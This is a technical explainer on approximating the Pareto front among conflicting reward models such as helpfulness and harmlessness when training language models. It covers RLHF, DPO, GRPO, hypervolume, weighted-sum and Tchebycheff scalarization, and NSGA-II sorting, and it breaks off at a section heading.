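# Approximating the Pareto front among conflicting reward models: sorting methods and gradient methods

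## What is the Pareto front of a model trained on several rewards?

The Pareto front is the set of best available trade-offs among goals that cannot all be maximized together. It matters for large language models because developers often train one model on several rewards at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, and past a certain point, improving one of these makes another worse.

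Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, print a conversation that shows the conflict. A user asks for the home address of a chief executive, and then mentions a plan to extort a couple of million from him. Here are four possible responses, with invented scores between 0 and 1:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A: gives the address | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: withholds the address, explains why the plan is a bad one, offers other help with money | 0.6 | 0.6 |
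| C: refuses in one sentence | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| D: repeats "What?" a dozen times | 0.1 | 0.5 |

(D may look like a joke, but one of the models that Gu and colleagues tested gave almost exactly this response.)

A reward model scores a response on one quality, so the table uses two. The pair of scores in each row is the response's reward vector. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

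One reward vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. B and C both dominate D. None of A, B and C dominates another, because each step down the table lowers helpfulness and raises harmlessness. If these four were the only possible responses, A, B and C would be Pareto optimal, and their reward vectors would form the Pareto front for this prompt.

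A response can be Pareto optimal and still be a poor choice, as with response A, which most people would call the wrong thing to say to an extortionist. Discarding dominated responses removes only those that nobody should want, whatever their priorities. Choosing among the rest depends on which rewards someone values more. It also follows that rewards need not conflict everywhere. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that several rewards can rise together while a model is still far from the front, and that the unavoidable trade-offs begin close to it. For example, a model that answers with D can improve on both rewards by learning to answer with B.

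### Single responses and whole policies

The definition of dominance carries over to policies, with averages in place of single scores. For M reward models, the coordinates of a policy π are its expected rewards

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; r_i(x, y), \qquad i = 1, \dots, M,$$

where x is a prompt from the collection D, y is a response that the policy gives to it, and r_i is the i-th reward model. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses "Pareto set" for the policies that no other policy dominates and "Pareto front" for their reward vectors. Both depend on which policies count as attainable. A small model has a different front from a large one, and a restriction on which parameters may change can only lower the front or leave it where it was.

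*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports reward vectors for policies that all started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. On the test prompts of a safety dataset, the starting model averaged 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness. Training on helpfulness alone took it to (9.52, −11.77). Training on harmlessness alone took it to (−7.21, 13.05), which the model achieved by refusing most prompts. The paper's method, which combines the gradients of the two rewards, reached (7.48, 7.92). This policy dominates the starting model but neither of the single-reward policies. Those two don't dominate the starting model either, because each scored much lower than it on the other reward. Three of the four policies are therefore non-dominated within this group, but they may not lie on the true front, since a better training run might dominate all three.

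A policy can give only Pareto-optimal responses and still not be on the Pareto front of policies. For example, a policy might toss a coin between A and C on the extortion prompt. Both responses are Pareto optimal, but the policy averages (0.55, 0.55), so a policy that always gives B, at (0.6, 0.6), dominates it. If B scored only (0.5, 0.5), it would still be a Pareto-optimal response, because neither A nor C would dominate it, but the coin-toss policy would dominate the policy that always gives B. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) states more generally that random mixtures of policies dominate the front where it bends inwards.

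A deterministic policy can also fall short of the Pareto front, even if each of its responses is Pareto-optimal for its prompt. Suppose we add a second prompt, an ordinary medical question, with two Pareto-optimal responses: a fuller one scoring (0.8, 0.7) and a cautious one scoring (0.3, 0.8). A policy that gives A to the extortionist and the cautious response to the patient averages (0.6, 0.5). One that gives B to the extortionist and the fuller response to the patient averages (0.7, 0.65), which is better on both rewards. Compared with the second policy, the first gains 0.3 in helpfulness on the extortion prompt but loses 0.4 on the other reward, and on the medical prompt it loses 0.5 in helpfulness to gain only 0.1 on the other reward. So training on Pareto-optimal responses does not by itself produce a Pareto-optimal policy.

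Comparing policies by their average returns can also mislead. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a case in which one policy has one and a half times the expected return of another on both objectives but is still the worse choice if what matters is how well each episode combines the two. For example, a policy that yields (3, 0) half of the time and (0, 3) otherwise averages (1.5, 1.5), which dominates a steady (1, 1), but every outcome scores zero on one objective. Each chatbot user gets one response, not the average, so a model that alternates between reckless and useless responses may look better on the policy front than it does to its users.

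### Pareto stationarity

Training changes a policy's parameters θ in small steps, and a step can only use local information. Li and colleagues therefore define a weaker condition. A policy is Pareto stationary if no direction d in parameter space satisfies

$$\nabla J_i(\theta)^{\top} d > 0 \quad \text{for every } i,$$

that is, if no small change improves every reward at once. With two rewards this happens when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, or when one of them is zero. (Gradient conflict, a negative inner product between two gradients, is a milder state, in which some directions still improve both.)

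Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto stationary, but the reverse fails, sometimes badly. Consider a policy that answers the extortion prompt with D 99.9% of the time and splits the remainder evenly among A, B and C. Language models turn internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and in the simple case of one score z_k per response, the derivative of expected reward is

$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial z_k} = p_k \,\big(r_i(k) - J_i\big),$$

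where p_k is the probability of response k. The responses worth learning have tiny probabilities, and the common response has a reward almost equal to the average. Every derivative comes out below 0.0005 in size, for both rewards. The policy is very nearly stationary while the policy that always gives B dominates it by a wide margin. A proof that a method converges to a Pareto stationary point is thus a much smaller promise than a proof that it reaches the front.

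### How developers train on rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given responses. It minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where y_t is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the response and y_{<t} is everything before it. No reward appears in the formula. A developer who wants to teach a particular trade-off this way has to do it through the choice of responses. Rejection sampling does so by generating many responses and training only on those that pass a selection rule.

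Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings the reward in directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline. Supervised fine-tuning comes first. People then compare pairs of responses, and a reward model r learns to predict their choices under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ the logistic function. Finally the policy maximises

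$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\; r(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. β sets its weight. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. For this reason, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, applies the penalty at every token. It maximises the objective with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

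The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, adding any function of the prompt to a reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Scores for responses to the same prompt are therefore comparable, but scores for responses to different prompts may not be unless someone has normalised them. This is a problem for methods that look for dominance across a whole dataset, as Gu and colleagues do when they pick out the non-dominated prompt–response pairs. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* instead defines a separate front for each prompt.

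The KL penalty changes the objectives that define the front. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) gives each reward its own expected return and subtracts the penalty from each. A policy that earns high scores by moving far from the reference model therefore loses value on every objective, and may not be on the front even if its raw scores would have put it there. Many developers maximise a weighted sum of the rewards instead of working with a vector. The preference weights are fixed, non-negative numbers that sum to one and set how much each reward counts.

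Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The RLHF objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big),$$

in which Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one and is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues solve this equation for r and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss on pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

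$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\big( \beta\,(u_w - u_l) \big), \qquad u_k = \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x).$$

Here u_w and u_l are how much training has raised the log-probabilities of y_w and y_l above their values under the reference policy. Each step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. With several rewards, the difficulty is in labeling the data. The pair (B, D) has a clear winner, but A scores higher than C on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness, so someone must decide which of the two is y_w before the loss can be applied.

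Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) stays with reinforcement learning but makes it cheaper. PPO needs a value function, usually a second model about as large as the policy, to estimate how good a response ought to be. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaces that estimate with a comparison among responses. The policy generates a group of G responses to one prompt, and the advantage of response i is

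$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token of response i receives this advantage, and training maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the group. The clipping takes away the incentive to move ρ far from 1 in a single update.

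This saves memory, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts two copies of the model instead of three. But it requires more sampling, because each response is compared only with the others sampled for the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. Some later work, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), drops the KL term.

Applying the formula to the four responses to the extortion prompt as one group, with the population standard deviation, gives A, B, C and D advantages of 1.41, 0.47, −0.78 and −1.09 on helpfulness, and −1.40, 0.20, 1.40 and −0.20 on harmlessness. Both rewards reinforce B and discourage D. A's two advantages almost cancel, so their sum is about the same as it would be for a response that was average on both rewards.

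Adapters change how many parameters any of these methods has to train. In the most common kind, LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, a parameter matrix W₀ of size d × k stays frozen and training learns only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},$$

with the rank r much smaller than d and k. For a square matrix of 12,288 rows, the largest size that Hu and colleagues discuss, and a rank of 4, the correction has 98,304 numbers against about 151 million in the matrix itself. Adapters matter here because a front of policies means many policies. By their count, a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, take up about 354 gigabytes with adapters, against 35 terabytes as full copies.

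### Measuring a front with hypervolume

When a method returns several policies, the usual score for the whole set is hypervolume, which *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines as the size of the region that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two rewards, each policy spans a rectangle between the reference point and its own reward vector, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once.

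The points (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9) are now the average rewards of three policies, and the reference point is (0, 0). The first policy's rectangle has an area of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The second policy adds a strip 0.6 wide, from height 0.2 to 0.6, with an area of 0.24. The third adds a strip 0.2 wide, from height 0.6 to 0.9, with an area of 0.06. The total area is 0.48.

The property that made hypervolume popular is that it respects dominance. If for every point in one set there is a point in the other that is at least as good on every reward, and the same does not hold the other way round, then the second set has the larger hypervolume (given a reference point below all of them). Unfortunately a larger hypervolume does not imply any such thing, and when neither set dominates the other, the result can hang on the reference point. Compare the three policies with one balanced policy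 at (0.65, 0.65):

| Reference point | Three policies | One policy at (0.65, 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 3.28 | 2.72 |
| (0, 0) | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| (0.13, 0.13) | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A distant reference point favors the specialized policies at the ends of the front. With the reference point at (0.2, 0.2), they add nothing to the score, since each is no better than the reference point on one reward, and the single policy scores higher. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar example, in which one set scores 44 and another 40, but moving the reference point changes their scores to 48 and 49.

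*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common convention of going slightly below the worst value on each reward within the non-dominated set, for instance by a tenth of the range. Here that gives 0.2 − 0.07 = 0.13, the third row of the table, where the two sides are nearly equal. Sharing a convention makes papers comparable, but it doesn't determine how much the ends of the front should count.

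Rescaling a reward is less dangerous, provided the reference point is rescaled with it. Guerreiro and colleagues list among the hypervolume's main properties that rescaling does not change which set ranks higher. For example, multiplying every helpfulness score by 10 changes the hypervolumes measured from (0, 0) to 4.8 and 4.2 but keeps their order. If the reference point stays at (0.2, 0.2) while helpfulness grows tenfold, however, the three policies go from having the smaller hypervolume (0.16 against 0.20) to having the larger (2.86 against 2.84). A hypervolume is close to meaningless without its reference point and normalisation, and such numbers should not be compared across papers.

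Set size also matters, because adding a point can never lower the hypervolume. Gu and colleagues compare sets of eleven policies from some methods with sets of only five from others, to limit costs. This gives the methods with eleven policies an advantage of unknown size.

### What it takes to approximate the front

The true front of policies may contain infinitely many points, so any practical method returns a small set to represent it. *FedPref* (2025) evaluates such a set by its closeness to the true front and its diversity along it. Either property alone is easy to achieve but of little use. The two specialists that Li and colleagues trained lie very far apart, but neither suits a user who wants a moderately careful assistant. Their balanced policy suits that user well, but it is only one point. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) uses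 a finer division, separating how far a set extends from how evenly it fills the space between, and treating the number of solutions as a quality of its own.

For language models, closeness is harder to check than coverage. Nobody knows where the true front of a 7-billion-parameter model lies, so researchers can only show that one set of policies beats another, usually by hypervolume or on a plot. Coverage is mostly limited by compute. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that methods that keep many policies can approximate the entire front but require significant computation.

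Two families of methods are designed to approximate the Pareto front. Sorting methods, such as that of Gu and colleagues, rank sampled responses or whole models by dominance, then keep or reinforce the highest-ranked. Gradient methods, such as that of Li and colleagues, compute a separate gradient for each reward and combine them into an update meant to improve all the rewards, even where they conflict.

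## When does a weighted sum of rewards miss part of the front?

The simplest way to look for the Pareto front is to train policies on fixed weighted sums of the rewards. A developer picks preference weights, say 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, trains a policy on the weighted sum, and repeats this with other weights until there are enough policies to choose from. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) calls this MORLHF, for multi-objective RLHF. It needs no new algorithm, since PPO and GRPO can optimize a weighted sum like any other reward. Most studies of alignment with several objectives combine the rewards into one number in some way, according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026).

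A weighted sum of rewards cannot reach the concave parts of a Pareto front, and papers often use this to justify more elaborate methods. Whether this limitation matters for a language model depends on whether the front consists of responses or policies.

### The objection for single responses

Suppose a new prompt has three possible responses. On two rewards, A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With a weight of w on the first reward and 1 − w on the second, their weighted scores are w, 1 − w and 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no value of w selects C.

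On a plot of the two rewards, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope is set by w. Maximising the weighted sum means moving this line up and to the right as far as it can go while still touching an attainable point. The points it touches there have the highest score. C lies below the line from A to B, so at any slope the moving line passes C before it reaches at least one of A and B. If C scored (0.6, 0.6), it would lie above the line from A to B, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

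Gu and colleagues raise this objection about selecting training data. On a concave front, only the endpoints get the highest weighted score, so a developer who selects by that score never picks the trade-offs in between. They add that two responses can have the same weighted score but make very different trade-offs between the rewards, as A and B do at w = 0.5.

### Why the policy front has no dents

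Policies can be mixed. Suppose a developer answers each prompt with policy π with probability t, and with policy π′ otherwise. The average rewards of this mixture are

$$J_i\big(t\pi + (1-t)\pi'\big) = t\,J_i(\pi) + (1-t)\,J_i(\pi') \quad \text{for every } i.$$

If two reward vectors are attainable, every point on the straight line between them is attainable too, so the set of attainable reward vectors is convex. A policy that tosses a coin between A and B averages (0.5, 0.5) and therefore dominates the policy that always gives C.

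A limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model does not change this, because the KL divergence is convex in the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(t\pi + (1-t)\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + (1-t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If two policies stay within a KL budget, so does any mixture of them, because the KL term is convex. Subtracting a KL penalty from each reward leads to the same conclusion, since a mixture's penalty is at most the average penalty of its parts. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) also relies on a linear reward term and a convex KL term when it chooses one token at a time.

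By the supporting hyperplane theorem, every Pareto-optimal point of a convex set maximises some weighted sum with non-negative preference weights. If a reward vector in a non-convex set maximises no such sum, then some lottery over other attainable vectors beats it on every reward, as with C. Otherwise it would lie on the outer edge of the set of lotteries, and a line touching the set there would give the weights of a sum that it maximises.

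With a KL penalty, the exact solution of the RLHF objective carries over, with the weighted sum in place of the single reward:

$$\pi^*_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x, y)\Big).$$

For one prompt, the objective can be written as β log Z_w(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*_w). *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) rewrites it this way for a single reward. The log Z_w(x) term does not depend on the policy, and the KL term is zero only when π equals π*_w, so there is exactly one optimum. This assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, which *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) states as a condition of its own derivation.

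Here is what the formula gives for A, B and C if the reference model chooses each a third of the time and β is 0.1:

| w | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | (0.48, 0.48) |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | (0.83, 0.15) |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.05 | (0.95, 0.04) |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 | (0.99, 0.01) |

C keeps some probability only because the reference model assigned it some. Even at w = 0.5, C has less than half of its original probability, and a smaller β would remove most of what remains.

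### Why someone might still want C every time

Suppose the user asks about taking far more than the usual dose of a medicine. A explains how to do it, B refuses to discuss the medicine, and C gives general information and suggests calling a pharmacist. The coin-toss policy has better average rewards than C, but half of its users get a dangerous answer and the other half get a useless one. A hospital would probably prefer C. A user who wants A can also keep asking, and the probability that the coin-toss policy gives A at least once in five tries is 97%.

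Since C is not on the policy front, a more thorough search of that front would not find it. A developer who wants C has to change what the training maximizes. For example, they could score each response by the lower of its two rewards. A and B then score 0, C scores 0.4, and ordinary reinforcement learning on this single number favors C. The developer has to take the minimum for each response before averaging. The lower of the two *average* rewards is 0.5 for the coin toss and 0.4 for C, so training on that number would favor the coin toss again.

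*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that a weighted sum lets a gain in helpfulness make up for a violation of safety or privacy, when some harms should be unacceptable however large the gain. This is a good objection, but it is unrelated to concavity, since it would apply just as much if every front were convex.

### Lu, Herman and Yu on reinforcement learning

The mixtures above choose a policy once per response. In reinforcement learning more generally, an agent moves through a series of states and picks an action in each. Most algorithms look for a stationary policy, in which the action probabilities depend only on the current state. Averaging the action probabilities of two stationary policies does not generally average their returns. It therefore isn't obvious that the attainable returns form a convex set, and for more than a decade researchers believed that they didn't.

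Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that they do. Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, an infinite horizon with discounting, and stationary policies that may randomise. It follows that every Pareto-optimal policy of this kind maximises some weighted sum. (They point out that one can also derive the convexity from older work on occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.)

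A language model is an easy case because its state is the prompt plus all the text so far, so it never returns to an earlier state. We can write a mixture of two models as one model whose next-token probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Each model's weight is proportional to its share of the mixture times the probability that it would have produced the text so far.

Lu and colleagues give two reasons why weighted sums often find so few distinct policies in practice. Most algorithms favor deterministic policies, which only cover the corners of the attainable set, and almost every choice of preference weights selects a corner. Without a KL penalty, our example gives A for every w above 0.5 and B for every w below it. At exactly 0.5, A, B and all their mixtures are tied, and the algorithm returns an arbitrary one. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for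 Multi-Objective MDPs?*, show that the attainable set in the discounted case is a convex polytope with deterministic policies at its corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has a similar result for long-run average costs.

Lu and colleagues propose adding a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the entropy of the action probabilities. This rounds off the corners of the front, so each choice of preference weights has one optimal reward vector, which moves continuously as the weights change and covers the whole front. RLHF already has such a term in its KL penalty, which equals an entropy bonus, apart from a constant, when the reference model is uniform. The added term somewhat distorts the original problem. On a simulated hopping robot, the strongest entropy term they tried lowered the final performance.

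In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accept the result but show two limits. If policies must be deterministic, some Pareto-optimal ones may maximise no weighted sum. And if the front has a flat stretch, preference weights can't single out a point on it, even when policies may randomise. They recommend Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable value on each reward. In our example, with equal preference weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for always giving A, 0.3 for always giving C, and 0.25 for the coin toss. So this method returns the coin toss if policies may randomise, and C if they must be deterministic.

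Even when a weighted sum can reach every point on the front, a few training runs may also cover it unevenly. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that with a KL penalty the weighted sum can reach the whole front, but evenly spaced preference weights give unevenly spaced policies. In the table above, for example, if w goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, eight of the eleven policies score at least 0.95 on one reward and less than 0.04 on the other. The paper's method measures the gaps between the policies found so far, adjusts the preference weights to even them out, and continues training. It was tested on a model with half a billion parameters that summarises Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for factual faithfulness. Compared with evenly spaced weights and the same amount of training, the method increased hypervolume from 3.76 to 4.03 and reduced the ratio of the largest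 gap to the smallest from 5.9 to 2.9, although this ratio varied a great deal between batches of prompts.

Differences in the rewards' scales make preference weights even harder to choose. If someone multiplies the first reward by 10, the switch from B to A moves from w = 0.5 to w = 1/11. A developer who tries only round values of w may then never find a balanced policy.

### Hu and colleagues on networks of limited capacity

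All of this assumes that the model can represent any policy, including mixtures of policies. A network of fixed size can't, and mixing the policies of two such networks may give a policy that no network of that size can represent. *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization* (2025) notes that the policies that deep networks can represent often form a non-convex set. The set of their reward vectors may therefore have a dent, though it doesn't have to.

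In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) found dents in the Pareto front of two-layer linear networks that learn k regression tasks from the same inputs. The networks have a shared layer of width q and a separate output for each task. If q is at least k, the network can fit every task as well as a linear model can, and the front is a single point. If q is smaller, fitting one task better can mean fitting another worse. They analysed two cases, q = 1 and q = k − 1, and found that the attainable losses form up to 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. Weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal networks where these surfaces meet, and the missed networks are often balanced across tasks.

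For q = 1, a weighted sum reaches the whole front if we can flip the signs of some tasks' best linear predictions so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. Under mild technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. Two tasks always meet it, since flipping one sign is enough, but three tasks don't if every pair starts out negatively correlated.

For example, suppose the best predictions for three tasks are vectors of length 1, with an inner product of −0.2 between each pair. A network of width one can capture only one direction, and its score on each task is the squared length of the projection of that task's vector onto this direction. One network scores (0.36, 0.36, 0.36), and no other network of this size dominates it. Three others score (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.8). For any preference weights that sum to 1, at least one of these three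 has a weighted score of 0.4 or more, so maximizing the weighted sum never selects the balanced network.

Hu and colleagues also looked for the effect in real data, using three tasks from a robotics dataset that fail the test. They trained 100,000 networks of width one, each on a weighted sum with random preference weights. The results clustered near the corners and edges of the front and left much of the middle empty, while two gradient methods found solutions there. Better optimisation of the weighted sum would not have filled the gap, because the theorem holds even when the sum is optimised exactly.

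They fix this by randomising between networks, which makes the attainable set convex again. In the example, picking one of the three specialized networks at random averages (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and dominates the balanced one. The balanced network is therefore like C, and someone may want it for similar reasons, either because they want every prediction to be moderately good or because they don't want to store three networks.

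It's unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Hu and colleagues list the linear networks, the shared inputs and the two extreme widths as limitations. Also, their tasks conflict only because the network is too small, whereas no language model, however large, can both give an extortionist an address and withhold it.

The weighted sum does better in experiments than the theory suggests. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the task losses, with standard regularization, matched or beat more complex optimizers. Hu and colleagues don't dispute such findings, but argue that theory has yet to explain them for modern networks. The position was much the same in *AutoScale* (2025), which accepts the theoretical failure, cites several large experiments in which the weighted sum did as well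 as other methods or better, and identifies the effort of finding good preference weights as the main open problem.

### Which objections apply to language models?

Recent papers on language models still state the objection without these distinctions. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) states that fixed preference weights provably fail on non-convex regions of the front, and *One Model for All* (2026) makes much the same claim about MORLHF. The theorem is sound, but it applies only if the front has a non-convex region. The front can't have one when policies may randomise freely, but it easily can when the choice is among single responses, so the objection does hold for anyone who filters data by weighted score.

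Deterministic policies are in between. A model that always outputs its most likely response cannot randomize between responses, so on a single prompt its front is the front of individual responses, including any dents. But if two prompts both offer A, B and C, it can give A to one and B to the other, which averages (0.5, 0.5) without randomness. With thousands of prompts, there are so many such combinations that I expect any dents to be very small.

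The remaining possible causes are limited networks and imperfect training. Limited networks can produce dents in the front, but nobody knows how large these are in a language model. The convexity results describe the best policy for given preference weights, and a training run may end far from it. For example, the policy that almost always answers "What?" is nearly stationary under any weighted sum, so training can get stuck there. Changing the preference weights during training might still lead to a better policy than keeping them fixed, even if that better policy is the optimum for some fixed weights. *Projection Optimization* (2025) changes the weights for a different purpose, maximising a non-linear combination of rewards by solving a series of weighted-sum problems. So if another method beats fixed preference weights on a language model, I would first guess that it trains more easily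 or spreads its policies better, not that it reaches a part of the front that no weighted sum could.

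## How does non-dominated sorting rank candidates, and when does it stop discriminating?

Non-dominated sorting ranks candidates using only the order of their scores on each reward. It needs no preference weights, so nobody has to decide in advance how much harmlessness a point of helpfulness is worth. The candidates can be responses to one prompt or whole policies scored by their average rewards.

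The usual procedure for non-dominated sorting is part of NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Deb, Pratap and colleagues introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2002) for problems with several objectives. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of them, and selects the next population from the results. NSGA-II is the most studied algorithm of its kind, with around 60,000 citations according to *SPEA2+* (2026).

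### Sorting into layers

Here are seven new candidates with scores on two rewards:

| Candidate | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Dominated by | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | none | 1 |
| B | 7 | 6 | none | 1 |
| G | 6 | 7 | none | 1 |
| C | 3 | 8 | none | 1 |
| D | 6 | 5 | B, G | 2 |
| E | 2 | 7 | G, C | 2 |
| F | 5 | 1 | A, B, G, D | 3 |

The algorithm compares every pair once. For each candidate, it stores a count of the candidates that dominate it and a list of those it dominates. Candidates with a count of zero form layer 1. The algorithm then goes through their lists and subtracts one from a candidate's count each time that candidate appears. In the example, this lowers the counts of D and E from 2 to 0, so they form layer 2, and lowers F's count from 4 to 1. Going through D's list then lowers F's count to 0, so F forms layer 3.

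N candidates form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair takes at most a few comparisons per reward, so sorting on M rewards takes on the order of MN² comparisons. Deb and colleagues point out that the earlier version of the algorithm could need on the order of MN³, because it compared the remaining candidates again for every layer. The faster version uses more memory, since its lists can hold on the order of N² entries. None of this matters much for language models. Sorting 1,000 responses on three rewards takes about 1.5 million comparisons of two numbers, far less work than generating one response.

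### Crowding distance, tournaments and survival

Layers leave many ties. NSGA-II breaks them with the crowding distance, which favors candidates that have few others near them in their layer. For a candidate x it is

$$c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{r_i(x_i^{+}) - r_i(x_i^{-})}{r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}},$$

where x_i⁺ and x_i⁻ are the candidates just above and just below x when the layer is in order of reward i, and the denominator is the range of reward i within the layer. The candidates at either end of an ordering have an infinite distance.

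In layer 1, both rewards have a range of 6. B's neighbors on both rewards are A and G, which are 3 apart on the first and 5 apart on the second, so B's crowding distance is 3/6 + 5/6 ≈ 1.33. G's neighbors are 4 and 2 apart, which gives 1.0. A and C are at the ends of the layer, so they are kept. If one member has to be dropped, it is G, because its crowding distance is smaller than B's.

NSGA-II uses this ranking twice in each generation. To choose a parent, it holds a tournament between two candidates drawn at random. The one in the better layer wins, or the one with the larger crowding distance if they share a layer. So A beats D, and B beats G. Once N parents have produced N offspring, the algorithm sorts all 2N together and fills the N places in the next population layer by layer, until it reaches a layer that does not fit. It fills the remaining places from that layer, taking the candidates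 with the largest crowding distance first. Because parents compete with their offspring, a good candidate is not dropped just because its offspring are worse.

If there is room for five of our seven candidates, all of layer 1 survives, and one place is left for either D or E, the only two candidates in the next layer. Both are endpoints of that layer, so both have infinite crowding distance and the tie is broken at random. If there is room for three, A, C and B survive.

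The infinite distances preserve the extremes of the front, which improves coverage, but with reward models the extremes are often candidates that nobody wants, such as the response that gives an extortionist the address. Preserving them also makes the ranking sensitive to errors at the ends. If a noisy reward model had scored E 8.1 instead of 7 on the second reward, E would have moved from layer 2 to a guaranteed place in the next population, despite having the lowest score on the first reward.

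A smaller flaw affects the middle of the front. The original NSGA-II computes the crowding distances once and then removes as many candidates as it needs to, so it can remove both of two close neighbors. For example, suppose a layer has scores (0, 10), (2, 8), (4.9, 5.1), (5.1, 4.9), (8, 2) and (10, 0), and there is room for four. The two balanced candidates have the smallest distances, 0.62 each, because they are so close to each other. NSGA-II removes both, which leaves nothing between (2, 8) and (8, 2). Recomputing the distances after each removal would have kept one of them.

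### Which parts depend on the scale of a reward?

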